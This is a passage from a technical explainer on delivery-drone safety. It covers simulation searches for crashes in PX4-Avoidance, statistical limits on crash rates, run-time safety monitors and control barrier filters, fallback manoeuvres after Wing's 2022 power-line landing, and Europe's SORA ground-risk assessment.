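This method needs a measurable error, but a network that turns images directly into commands doesn't output a distance that could be compared with the true one. Engineers could instead put a bound on how close the drone comes to obstacles in test flights.

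The guarantee also assumes that new flights resemble the calibration flights. A bound calibrated in dry weather doesn't apply in rain like that reported at Pendleton. Even adding the margin can break the assumption, because the drone then flies a different path and takes different images.

The bound also holds only on average over all flights. If one flight in ten passes a cable and the drone misjudges every cable, a 90% bound can still hold. Engineers can calibrate separately for cables, but a 99% bound would then require at least 99 flights past surveyed cables.

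## Searching for crashes in simulation: tests of the PX4 avoidance software

Most test flights end well, so engineers learn little from them about how a drone fails. A simulated crash does no damage, so a program can search for one by moving obstacles around until the simulated drone hits something. Researchers have mostly done this with PX4 and its add-on module PX4-Avoidance. PX4 is an open-source autopilot that runs on many research and commercial drones. Amazon's software is not public, so outsiders can't run the same search on the MK30.

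PX4 computes the next points on the drone's route as if there were no obstacles. PX4-Avoidance checks them against the view from a single forward-facing stereo camera and replaces any that lead too close to an obstacle. The drone has to turn to see what is beside it. The module is not designed for complex scenes with moving obstacles, so the tests use only stationary obstacles.

### Place the boxes, fly, score, move the boxes

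*Simulation-based Test Case Generation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella, 2023) introduced the search program now called Surrealist. The same group built Aerialist, a test bench that reads a file describing the drone, its mission and the obstacles, builds the scene in a simulator, flies the mission several times in parallel and collects the flight logs.

Surrealist starts from a layout that the drone passes safely and changes one property of one box at a time. For example, it tries the box 4 m further left and 4 m further right, flies each version ten times and scores the flights. If one version scores better, it becomes the new starting point. After several moves in the same direction, the step doubles. If neither version scores better, the step halves. The search continues until the simulation budget runs out or no change improves the score.

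The score is

score = S + 2m

Here *m* is the drone's closest approach to any box, and *S* is the smallest total of its distances to all the boxes at any one point on the path. If the drone passes 3 m from one box and 5 m from the other at its tightest point, the score is 8 + 6 = 14. If it passes at 1 m and 2 m, the score is 3 + 2 = 5. Lower scores mean more dangerous flights, and a layout's score is the lowest from its ten flights.

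The closest approach, *m*, would be a poor guide to the search on its own. While the second box is far away, moving it 4 m nearer doesn't change *m*, because the drone still comes closest to the first box. But *S* falls, so the search can continue in the right direction.

### Two boxes and a drone that hesitates

In the experiment that exposed a failure, the simulated drone had to climb to 10 m, fly to a point about 50 m away and return to a landing spot beside its start. A box 8 m by 5 m and 20 m tall stood on the direct route. The researchers put a second box of the same size 15 m to its right, too far away to affect the flight. With the boxes in these positions, the drone's closest approach was about 3.4 m.

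Surrealist could move only the second box, and moved it almost 8 m towards the first. The drone then hesitated, took different paths on identical runs and often flew very close to the first box. Khatiri and colleagues ran the search ten times, and each search ended with a layout that could make the drone crash. On average, the drone hit a box in 25% of its flights through these final layouts and came within 1.5 m of one in another 59%.

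Moving the boxes even closer together made the flights safe again, because the drone then always went around the left of the first box. An intermediate gap was dangerous, probably because it looked passable from some positions and blocked from others. A tester who tried only a wide gap and a closed gap would have missed the problem.

*When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues, 2025) examines this hesitation in about 5,000 simulated flights. It shows four layouts that differ only in a slight shift of the right-hand box. In one the drone flew smoothly and safely, in another it wavered but stayed clear, in a third it flew smoothly but too close, and in the last it wavered and crashed. Depending on the set of flights, the drone wavered beforehand in 64% to 89% of the unsafe cases, and the rest came without this warning.

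A search needed about 37 layouts on average to reach its final result, or about 370 simulated flights. Each batch of ten parallel flights took about six and a half minutes, so a search took roughly four hours.

### A yearly competition

In 2024 the organisers of the Search-Based and Fuzz Testing workshop (SBFT) ran a competition on this problem, with Aerialist as the common platform and Surrealist as the baseline. Under the rules in *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues, 2024), each program could place up to four boxes, all taller than the drone's flight height, and had to leave the drone a physically possible route. Each program had 200 simulated flights for each of six missions.

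The seven programs, including Surrealist, submitted 1,927 layouts from at most 8,400 simulated flights. The organisers reran up to 20 layouts per program and mission, five times each. A flight earned five points if it came within 25 cm of a box, two if it came within a metre, and one if it came within 1.5 m. The organisers reduced the score for long flights, layouts with many boxes and paths nearly the same as others.

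The 2025 edition cut the limits to three boxes and 100 simulated flights per mission. One entrant, *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025), picked out promising layouts with a simplified simulator that ran the same planner about ten times as fast. ICST, a software-testing conference, and SBFT shared the 2026 edition and ranked their entrants separately. The organisers' UAV Testing Competition dataset includes wind as well as obstacles, which makes the simulated flights a little more realistic.

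In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) compared a new method with entrants from all three years. They first simulated 2,716 random layouts of two boxes, 265 of which (about 10%) brought the drone within 1.5 m of a box. They then trained a small neural network to predict how close the drone would come from the size, position and angle of the boxes. The network can check a layout almost instantly, so only those it predicts will bring the drone closest need to be simulated. With this filter, 375 of 900 simulated flights (42%) came within 1.5 m.

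The network is not accurate enough to replace the simulator. Its typical error was 0.5 m on layouts like those it was trained on, but 0.7 to 1.5 m on the three competition missions, which is large compared with the 1.5 m limit. Its error was largest on missions whose routes crossed the obstacle area more than once, because it was trained on a single straight crossing.

### Failures that don't recur

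A layout that once brought the drone too close may not do so again. Shrinah and colleagues recalculated the results on three missions that all the editions shared, and counted a layout as critical if the closest approach, averaged over three reruns, was under 1.5 m. The totals below sum their counts for the competition entrants, assuming that the organisers reran 20 layouts per program and mission, or all of them if there were fewer. The totals exclude Shrinah and colleagues' own method, and Surrealist in 2024, for which no counts survive.

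| Edition | Layouts rerun | Critical on average | Share | Best entrant | Worst entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 287 | 117 | 41% | 79% | 16% |
| 2025 | 244 | 102 | 42% | 67% | 8% |
| 2026 | 169 | 85 | 50% | 77% | 35% |

Shrinah and colleagues' method scored 88% under the 2024 rules and 97% under the later ones, partly because the later rules let a program choose its 20 strongest layouts.

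These shares don't only reflect how often failures recur, because some programs may have submitted layouts that had never failed. One 2026 entrant submitted 100 layouts per mission, as many as it was allowed to simulate, so it probably did not filter them. Averaging also hides some real failures. If a drone crashes in one of three flights and passes 3 m clear in the other two, its average closest approach is 2 m, and the layout does not count as critical.

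Repeated flights matter most for failures that happen only sometimes. A layout with a 25% crash rate has a 75% chance of producing no crash in one flight, 24% in five flights and 6% in ten. A developer who flies each layout once and deletes the ones that pass would discard most layouts like Surrealist's.

The number of critical layouts also overstates the number of distinct failures. In 2025 the organisers scored diversity by how much the boxes in different layouts overlapped, with 1 meaning no overlap. Surrealist's layouts scored about 0.2, so they were close variants of each other, while Shrinah and colleagues' method scored 0.85 to 0.94. Varied layouts can still produce similar failures. Under the 2026 rules, which measured layouts and flight paths separately, the same method had the most varied layouts on every mission but ranked third or fourth of four for varied flight paths. Many of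 its 375 critical flights may therefore share one cause in PX4-Avoidance. The competition does not count faults in the code, so the number of separate faults is unknown.

### Whether a real drone would crash too

The best evidence that the simulator resembles reality comes from a single flight. Khatiri's group flew a real PX4 drone at a height of 3 m across an empty car park, around a cargo container 12 m long and 2.5 m high. They then used Surrealist to adjust a simulated box to bring the simulated path closer to the logged one. The largest gap between the two paths fell from 6.9 m to 1.1 m on average with one starting layout, and from 2.3 m to 1.1 m with another. By a related measure, the simulated path matched the real one almost as closely as repeated simulations of the same layout matched each other.

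The search reproduced the drone's path well but its surroundings less well. In the best run from the first starting layout, the search began with a 3 m cube, shifted it 2 m, turned it by 30 degrees and added 2.8 m to its height. The final box's longest side was 5.8 m, less than half the length of the real container. Because the search can choose any box that produces the right path, it can compensate for errors in the simulated camera or drone. An error of about a metre is also too large to distinguish a near miss from a crash.

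No one appears to have published a flight of a real drone through a layout that one of these searches found. The search that exposed the two-box failure started from a mission that existed only in the simulator, not from the real flight. *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, a doctoral thesis by MazraehKhatiri (2026), who also publishes as Khatiri, describes the gap between simulation and reality as its central problem.

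The missing real-world experiment would need few flights. If the simulated 25% crash rate also held in reality, ten flights through the layout would have a 94% chance of including at least one crash. The 20 m boxes would be hard to build, but a drone flying at 3 m would need much lower ones, and fabric walls would limit the damage from crashes. Layouts with only two boxes, which some competition entrants produced, are the easiest to rebuild.

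Even a confirmed failure would represent only part of what delivery drones encounter. The competition's obstacles are solid, upright boxes that a stereo camera should detect easily. None of these searches tested whether the drone would detect a cable or a lattice boom, the kinds of obstacle that MK30s have struck in Waco, Huntington Woods and Tolleson.

### What a clean record proves

Searching for crashes shows that a drone can fail, but regulators and neighbours also want to know how often it does. The direct way to find out is to count flights. The limit given earlier, based on Amazon's 5,166 test flights, comes from a statistical formula called the rule of three.

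Suppose every flight has the same chance *p* of a crash, independent of the others. The chance of *n* flights without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

The table applies the rule to Amazon's reported volume of nearly 6,000 flights a day.

| Crash rate to rule out | Clean flights needed | Time at 6,000 flights a day |
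|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 50 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 500 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | Almost 14 years |

The acceptable crash rate depends on who is underneath, but one crash in a million flights is a reasonable target for a service that plans hundreds of millions of flights a year. At the average length of Amazon's test flights, about ten and a half minutes, 3 million flights would keep one drone in the air for 60 years. In practice, only a fleet already delivering to customers can fly that much. If its true crash rate were one in 100,000 flights, about 30 drones would crash while the company gathered its evidence.

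The test is also hard to pass. Even a drone that crashes once in 10 million flights, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of crashing at least once in 3 million. A single crash raises the number of flights needed from 3 million to about 4.7 million. If Amazon's two collisions near homes in 2026 had occurred over a million deliveries, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 160,000.

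### When the count starts again

The formula assumes that *p* stays the same, but a software change can alter it. Clean landings before the update that caused the Pendleton crashes, however many there were, would have been evidence only about the old height software. If a company changed its avoidance software every month, 6,000 flights a day would give each version about 180,000 flights, which could show only that its crash rate was below one in 60,000.

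Resetting the flight count to zero after every change is too strict. A new message in the customer's app can't affect how a drone avoids a tree, so earlier flights still count. A new threshold for detecting obstacles can affect avoidance, and a change to how computing time is shared might, if it delays the planner. For each change, someone has to justify counting the earlier flights.

Flights in new places raise the same problem. A clean record over the flat, dry suburbs of Phoenix is weak evidence that a drone will be safe over streets with old trees and overhead cables, even if the software is identical.

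Hard layouts from earlier searches help here because engineers can rerun them on each new version in hours. MazraehKhatiri describes how ANYbotics, a Swiss maker of four-legged inspection robots, adapted Aerialist and Surrealist for its own robot. Over six months the tools found weaknesses that manual tests had missed, and the company now requires the simulated tests before each release. Such tests can show that a new version is worse than the old one on known problems, but they do not replace the lost flights.

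### Why a search gives no crash rate

Shrinah and colleagues' 42% measures how good their search is, not how dangerous PX4 drones are. A better search would raise the figure without any change to the drone. Their 10% for random layouts is not a rate for real flights either, because their generator gave equal weight to different kinds of layout, which are not equally common on real streets.

The crash rate in service depends on two factors for each kind of layout:

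crashes per flight = (chance that a flight meets the layout) × (chance of a crash if it does)

Surrealist estimates how likely a drone is to crash when it meets a given obstacle layout, but not how often flights meet one. For its two-box layouts, the chance of a crash was about 25% in simulation. With that same chance, the failure would cause one crash in 400,000 flights if one flight in 100,000 met such a layout, but one in 40 million if one flight in 10 million did.

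A search that finds no failures does not prove that the software is safe. In the 2024 competition, Surrealist scored zero on three of the six missions, but on each of those three, at least four other programs found layouts that brought the drone too close to an obstacle.

Engineers could estimate a crash rate by simulation if they sampled layouts as often as drones meet them, for example by choosing delivery addresses at random and building each scene from survey data. At five minutes per flight, a thousand computers could simulate 3 million flights in about ten days, and engineers could repeat the flights after every major change. The rule of three would then apply to the simulated drone. Applying the result to the real drone would require comparing simulated and real flights in many more cases than one flight around a container, including flights in rain, in wind and past cables.

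## Safety monitors and fallback manoeuvres: the drone that landed on a power line

At about 2 p.m. on Thursday 29 September 2022, a Wing drone delivering a food order came down on an 11,000-volt overhead line in Browns Plains, a suburb of Logan, south of Brisbane, Australia. Wing called it a "precautionary controlled landing". By that account, the drone broke off the delivery and landed on the line during a fallback manoeuvre, rather than flying into it on the way to the customer.

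The line stayed live at first. A spokesperson for the electricity company Energex, quoted in Government Technology's *What high-tech device caused a large power outage in Australia*, said "there was voltage tracking across the drone", meaning that current crept over its surface. The spokesperson said the drone then caught fire and fell. A drone touching only one wire carries almost no current, like a perched bird, so this one had presumably bridged the gap to a second wire or to the pole.

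Energex switched off the power supply so that it could examine the damage safely, according to Digital Trends' *Oops! Drone delivery crash knocks out power for thousands*. *Wing delivery drone crashes into power lines in Australia* (Wessling, 2022) reports that about 2,000 homes lost power for 45 minutes and 300 for three hours. Wing said in a statement carried by International Business Times that it had told Energex about the landing immediately and that the outage happened two hours later, during the retrieval. The accounts are consistent if Energex cut the power to deal with the drone, in which case the landing still caused the outage.

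Wing apologised and said it was evaluating the incident. There appears to be no public account of what caused the landing, and Energex could only guess that it was a malfunction or human error.

### Landing where nobody planned to land

DroneXL (2022) asked why the drone was above a power line, since flight-planning software should avoid them. This is probably because almost every suburban route crosses some lines. A drone at cruising height passes over them harmlessly, but an emergency landing can begin when a line is directly below. Planning a route clear of obstacles therefore doesn't guarantee that the drone can descend safely from every point on it.

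A rough estimate shows how often a drone landing blind would hit a power line. Suppose streets run 100 m apart, and each has one overhead line whose wires span a width of 2 m. A drone 1 m wide that descends vertically at a random spot then has about a 3% chance of touching a wire. If one flight in 10,000 ended in such a landing, an operator with 6,000 flights a day would have a drone touch a wire about once every eight weeks.

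A fallback landing therefore needs its own information about obstacles. The operator can survey clear landing spots in advance and store them on the drone. With spots 1 km apart along the route, a drone flying at 25 m/s is never more than 20 seconds from one. It still has to check for people and vehicles when it arrives. A drone that can't stay airborne for 20 seconds has to land on whatever is below, using sensors that often miss cables.

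### A simple backup for a complicated planner

Engineers call the general design run-time assurance. They check what a complicated planner does in flight instead of proving before take-off that it never makes a mistake. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to a 1998 paper on the "Simplex architecture". The planner normally flies the aircraft, but a much simpler backup controller, which engineers can test thoroughly or prove correct, can take over. A safety monitor checks whether the aircraft is close to a limit, and a switching rule determines when the backup takes control and when it gives control back.

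The US Air Force uses such a system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, on its F-16 fighters. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot passed out in a hard turn in May 2016 and his aircraft dived from over 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 ft above the ground. The unreliable controller in this case was a human, but the monitor doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so the same design can guard a planner like SANDO or a neural network.

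The standards body ASTM International issued a standard for this design, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The 2021 version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft*, requires designers to assure the monitor, the switch and the backup to the level set by a safety assessment, while the planner can remain "unassured". One aim of the revision was to let companies upgrade the planner after approval without repeating most of the work. This would ease the problem of restarting flight counts after each software change, because the evidence about an unchanged monitor and backup still holds.

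Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance does not replace the need for some confidence in the main controller (here, the planner). Even if the monitor worked perfectly, a planner that triggered a landing on every hundredth flight would put many drones down in unplanned places.

The F3269 rule most relevant to Logan is that, as Nagarajan and colleagues explain it, every condition in which the planner may operate needs both a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer has to add it or forbid flight in that condition. A drone over a street full of wires, with no stored landing spots and no means of detecting cables, has no landing that meets this rule. Under a strict reading, the designer would have to keep the drone away from that street or give it another fallback.

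### When to switch

Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at *v* = 10 m/s and its backup brakes at *a* = 5 m/s². The monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to respond, so the drone may travel for *t* = 0.4 seconds before it slows. With a margin *m* of 1 m for sensor error, the latest safe distance for the switch is

D = v t + v²/(2a) + m = 4 + 10 + 1 = 15 m.

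The table shows what happens at other distances if the whole 0.4 seconds passes before braking starts.

| Distance at the switch | Result |
|---|---|
| 25 m | Stops 11 m from the wall |
| 15 m | Stops 1 m from the wall |
| 12 m | Hits the wall at 4.5 m/s |
| 10 m | Hits the wall at 6.3 m/s |
| 8 m | Hits the wall at 7.7 m/s |

Switching to the fallback 3 m late, which is 0.3 seconds at this speed, turns a safe stop into a collision. Switching too early interrupts normal flight. A planner that brakes gently at 3 m/s² and is set to stop 3 m from the wall starts braking at about 20 m, so a monitor set to 25 m would interrupt every normal approach. Only settings between 15 and 20 m avoid both problems, which leaves a window of half a second. A fixed trigger distance can't work because the window also changes with speed. At 20 m/s the latest safe distance is 49 m.

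For the F-16, engineers found the equivalent window by experiment. Pilots flew at the ground from many angles and pulled up when they felt they had to. The engineers concluded that an automatic recovery was not a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. They also ranked doing no harm and not interfering above preventing collisions. One pilot said a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, and it would then prevent no collisions. A delivery drone has no pilot to switch off its monitor, but an operator whose drones keep abandoning deliveries would be tempted to loosen the threshold.

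If the planner regains control from the backup as soon as the drone is barely safe, the planner may accelerate towards the wall again, and the drone will then alternate between full thrust and full braking. A "latched" design avoids this by keeping the backup in control until the drone meets a separate condition, such as coming to a stop.

### A limit that tightens gradually

A control barrier function replaces the abrupt switch with a gradual limit. It is a quantity *h*, calculated from the drone's position and speed, that is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

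dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number the engineer chooses. When *h* is large it may fall quickly, but as it approaches zero it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. If α is 1 per second, *h* can lose at most 63% of its value in any second, so a drone that starts safe stays safe.

For the wall, a suitable *h* is the room that would be left after an emergency stop:

h = D − m − v²/(2a).

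If *u* is the drone's acceleration towards the wall, *h* changes at the rate −v(1 + u/a). Putting this into the condition and solving for *u* gives

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1).

The table applies this to the same drone at 10 m/s, with α = 1 and no allowance for delay.

| Distance to the wall | h | Most acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 m | 20 m | 5 m/s² |
| 21 m | 10 m | 0 (it may hold its speed) |
| 16 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² (it must brake) |
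| 11 m | 0 | −5 m/s² (it must brake fully) |

If the planner's command is within the limit, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the nearest allowed command. A larger α delays the intervention and makes it sharper. With α = 2, the drone could hold its speed until it was 16 m away.

With several obstacles, each one sets its own limit, and the filter looks for the command closest to the planner's that satisfies them all. Such a command may not exist. For example, a wall ahead may require braking at 4 m/s² while another drone approaching from behind requires acceleration. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) tests how limited thrust affects clearance and how often it leaves the filter with no command that satisfies every limit. It also finds that a drone can follow its planned path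 accurately and still be unsafe.

A filter needs a fallback when that happens. *FastBridge* (2026) describes a filter that always keeps a backup path ending in a hover at an obstacle-free position. This rule is sound for a few minutes, until the battery can no longer keep the drone in the air.

### States from which a collision is certain

Reachability analysis works backwards from a collision to compute every combination of position and speed from which no manoeuvre can prevent a crash. The monitor acts before the drone enters that set. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which hasn't hit the wall yet but can no longer avoid it.

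Even with perfect braking, a drone flying towards the wall at 10 m/s needs at least 10 m to stop, so from 8 m it can't avoid a collision. The boundary of the set for the wall is where *h* reaches zero in the example above, without the margin. To miss a pole, the drone might need to move 1.5 m sideways, which takes 0.77 seconds at 5 m/s². It travels 7.7 m forward in that time, so it can still avoid the pole from 8 m. A monitor whose only backup is braking would have intervened earlier. Reachability analysis covers every manoeuvre, so it restricts the planner only as much as safety requires.

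Computing the table gets harder with each number needed to describe the drone's motion. A table with 100 distances and 100 speeds has 10,000 entries. Position and velocity in three dimensions take six numbers, so a table at the same resolution has a trillion entries. With the drone's tilt and rotation included, the description takes twelve numbers. Engineers therefore simplify the model of the drone, compute the table before the flight, or approximate it.

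*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) approximates the reachability safety value with a neural network. On a ground robot, the value occasionally dipped slightly below zero, which should never happen, but the robot hit nothing because the obstacles on its map were larger than the real ones. The filter also steered a Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone with only four laser range sensors, which spun continuously so that the sensors covered every direction around it. This is encouraging for cheap hardware, but the approximation loses the certainty that makes reachability attractive.

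### A filter that limits acceleration

A drone's thrust sets its acceleration, so some recent filters limit acceleration directly. Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Acceleration Control Barrier Filter for Efficient UAV Obstacle Avoidance*, do this for moving obstacles. For each one, the drone's acceleration *u* towards it must satisfy

u ≤ (2/H²)(d − R − vH).

Here *d* is the distance between the drone and the obstacle, *v* is the speed at which they are closing and *H* is a short look-ahead of up to 0.4 seconds. *R* is the required clearance, which includes allowances for delay and for the obstacle speeding up. The gap must still be at least *R* after *H* seconds.

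With *R* = 1 m, *v* = 10 m/s and *H* = 0.4 s, an obstacle 6 m away limits acceleration towards it to 12.5 m/s², which has no effect because the simulated drone can't exceed 6 m/s². At 5 m the limit is zero. At 4.5 m the drone would have to accelerate away at 6.25 m/s², which it can't do. The limit therefore goes from having no effect to being impossible to meet within about a metre, which the drone covers in a tenth of a second.

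The filter alone would therefore often act too late. Mandaokar and Rinner add an early trigger that simulates many possible movements of the obstacle and starts avoidance if the worst 5% leave too little room. They also set the margin for tracking errors without assuming that the errors follow a bell curve, which widens it from 1.6 to 4.4 standard deviations for a 5% risk.

They compared the filter with three others in 3,000 simulated runs each. Two obstacles approached from 50 m away at closing speeds of about 11 m/s, and every method used the same early trigger.

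| Method | Runs without a collision | Computing time | Time to first command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandaokar and Rinner's filter | 99.64% | 0.44 ms | 1.4 ms |
| Standard barrier filter | 99.67% | 0.71 ms | 2.2 ms |
| Barrier filter that simulates a backup | 99.71% | 0.64 ms | 2.1 ms |
| Predictive controller | 99.71% | 0.96 ms | 3.2 ms |

The success rates are practically the same, differing by 0.07 percentage points, or two runs in 3,000. The new filter is faster because it corrects the most violated limit a fixed number of times instead of solving the whole optimisation. But at these closing speeds, the drone and obstacle get only 2 cm closer in the 1.8 ms it saves over the slowest method. The saving would matter more on a small drone's processor than on the laptop that ran the simulations.

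Detection and the trigger made far more difference. In a harder scenario, with obstacles starting 150 and 200 m away and noisier radar tracking, the filter succeeded in 82.5% of 1,000 runs, but in only 34.9% with a simpler trigger.

Mandaokar and Rinner then flew a Crazyflie 15 times in an area of about 2 by 3 m while a person threw objects at it. In five of the flights, another drone also approached it. It avoided everything, though in one flight its clearance fell to 20.1 cm, just above the required 20 cm. Fifteen flights without a collision show only that the collision rate in such conditions is probably below about 18%. If the filter still finds no safe command after tightening its settings, it steers the drone towards braking and landing as a last resort, so this fallback also needs somewhere to land.

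### Choosing a fallback manoeuvre

A good fallback leaves the aircraft in a state it can stay in. For a delivery drone, that means resting on clear ground. Fallback manoeuvres differ in how they get the drone there and in how they can fail to.

| Manoeuvre | What it needs | Whom or what it endangers |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | Nearly full thrust, a position estimate, battery power | Few people while the battery lasts, but the drone still has to land |
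| Return to the depot | Thrust, navigation, enough battery, a clear route | People under the route; anything on it that caused the trouble |
| Controlled landing | Thrust, a correct height, a clear spot and a clear way down | People, animals, vehicles and wires at the landing spot |
| Parachute | Enough height, a working trigger, motors that stop | People and traffic downwind; wires |
| Motor cut | Nothing | Anyone below or ahead |

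Hovering suits short problems, such as a planner needing another second to find a path, while returning suits faults that leave the aircraft able to fly. Neither helps if thrust is failing. A drone's rear motor lost power during a survey flight in Queensland in September 2025, and the aircraft hit the ground and was destroyed, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident RPAS, Wednesday 3 September 2025* (2025).

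A parachute needs no thrust and makes the impact much weaker. A 25 kg aircraft descending at 5 m/s lands with about 310 joules of energy, compared with about 24,500 after a free fall from 100 m without air resistance. However, the aircraft can't steer under the parachute. Descending from 100 m takes 20 seconds, during which an 8 m/s wind carries it 160 m sideways, possibly onto a road. The motors must also stop before the parachute opens, or the propellers may tangle the lines.

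A parachute also needs height to work. If the canopy takes two seconds to open, the aircraft may fall 20 m before it slows. A parachute therefore protects Zipline's aircraft at its 300 ft hover, but could not protect an MK30 dropping a parcel from 13 ft, among the wires.

Cutting the motors always ends the flight, but it is the last option because of the damage to the aircraft, as the Pendleton crashes showed. A drone also keeps moving forward as it falls, so one flying at 30 m/s and 60 m up could land about 105 m ahead. Cutting the motors can still be the right choice over empty land. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo-drone project in which the monitor ends the flight if the aircraft crosses its permitted boundary, because coming down in a field is better than flying on over a town.

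A fixed order of preference for fallback manoeuvres doesn't work, because hovering may be best over a motorway and landing best over a park. The drone may also face two dangers at once. NASA developed software for small drones that coordinated ground avoidance, a boundary limit and forced landings. Hobbs and colleagues describe it as dealing with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would, and point out that avoiding the ground could then carry the aircraft across its boundary. A manoeuvre that is usually safe can be wrong for the situation, as when the Cruise taxi pulled over with a woman beneath it.

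### When the monitor uses the same sensors

The main objection to all these designs is that the monitor relies on data that may be wrong or incomplete. In the wall example, *h* depends on the measured distance. If the sensor overestimates that distance by 3 m, the 1 m margin is gone and the drone hits the wall while the monitor still reports that the drone is safe. If a cable is missing from the data, the monitor has no *h* for it and never acts to avoid it.

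The experiments so far mostly don't address this objection, because they gave the filter nearly perfect data. In Mandaokar and Rinner's flights, cameras around the room measured the positions of the drone and the obstacles. The drone in *Policy Library CBF* (2026) also used room cameras to find its position. *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports three flights past nine cylinders whose exact positions and sizes the filter had in advance. These tests show that the filters can steer a drone around an obstacle it has located. SANDO's simulations suggest how much locating the obstacle in time matters, since most of its collisions when using a simulated camera came from late detection. A perfect monitor using the same camera would also have detected those obstacles late.

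Engineers can partly protect a monitor from sensor errors. F3269 puts an "input manager" in front of the monitor to compare independent measurements and check whether they are physically consistent. This can catch a height reading that drops 50 m in a tenth of a second, but not a cable that every sensor misses. Giving the monitor a different type of sensor from the planner's helps more. For example, a small upward-facing radar could detect a metal cable that the cameras had missed, and the monitor could then stop the drone's climb.

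The monitor can also treat unobserved air as occupied, as SANDO's corridors do, so the drone stops when a sensor returns nothing. This doesn't help when a lidar's pulses pass on either side of a wire and the map marks the air between them as free. The remaining protection in that case is flying slowly near the ground.

The F-16's automatic recovery system doesn't begin a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because a false recovery could fly a healthy aircraft into the ground and a pilot is normally there to fly it. A delivery drone can't use this approach because nobody is on board to take over. When its monitor detects that its own data are bad, the drone has to treat that as an emergency in itself and choose a fallback that doesn't depend on the failed sensor. If the height measurement has failed, the drone can't land normally. Its remaining options are to climb using barometer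 readings, deploy a parachute, or descend slowly until the accelerometers register the ground.

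## SORA: estimating the danger to people on the ground

No fallback manoeuvre is certain to end on clear ground, so regulators also have to decide how often a drone may come down at all. European regulators do this with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), published by the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), an international group of aviation authorities. Industry helped develop it, and a Wing employee helped lead the drafting. The current version, 2.5, is *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024).

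The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted version 2.5 in September 2025, and *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) kept version 2.0 in force beside it. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority uses an adapted version, set out in *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*. American delivery flights come under other rules, but the MK30 is still a useful worked example.

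SORA's target is fewer than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground who have no part in the operation. JARUS chose that figure so that drones would endanger bystanders no more than crewed aviation does.

### From size, speed and neighbours to a risk class

The operator starts by mapping where the drone will fly, how far it might stray before a fallback begins, and a ground buffer where it should come down if the operator loses control. As a starting point, JARUS suggests a buffer as wide as the drone's flying height. That is too narrow for a fast drone. With EASA's standard drag figures, a 36 kg drone whose motors stop while it is flying 60 m up at 30 m/s lands about 80 m ahead.

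The operator then looks up a ground risk class from the drone's size, its top speed and the highest population density under the route and buffer. These are the classes for drones up to 8 m across:

| People per km² | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uninvolved (controlled ground) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
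| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA |

JARUS describes the band below 5,000 people per km² as single-family homes on small lots, apartment complexes and commercial buildings. If the MK30 is no more than 3 m across and its top speed is under 35 m/s, it falls in class 6 in this band. Starting from the band below 5 people per km², each row down the table multiplies the number of people at risk by ten, and each column to the right multiplies the area a crash would cover by ten. An increase of one class therefore means roughly ten times the danger to people on the ground.

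Using the highest density makes the result depend on the size of the map's squares. *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem* (Cernan, Denele and Markert) gives the example of a lone house with five residents. On a map with squares 200 m wide, which JARUS recommends for low flights, the house's square has 125 people per km². That puts the route in the "under 500" band, although the area is farmland. The paper proposes averaging each square with its eight neighbours. If those were empty, the density would fall to 14 people per km² and the class would drop by one. The criticism is fair for farmland, but in a town the peak may be a school or a market, and averaging would hide it.

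### Shelter, parachutes and aircraft overhead

Operators can earn reductions in the class. Each point should stand for a cut of about 90% in the risk.

- Shelter earns one or two points, because most people are indoors most of the time and a roof may stop the drone.
- Restrictions on when and where the drone flies earn one or two.
- Observers who watch the ground during the flight earn one.
- A softer impact, for example under a parachute, earns one or two.

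The number of points depends on how good the measure is and how well the operator can prove it, and the weaker of the two sets the rating. An excellent parachute supported only by the operator's word rates as "low", which earns no points. For shelter, the operator of a 36 kg drone would have to show that it would not go through the roof of an ordinary house. If the operator could show this, the MK30 would drop from class 6 to class 5.

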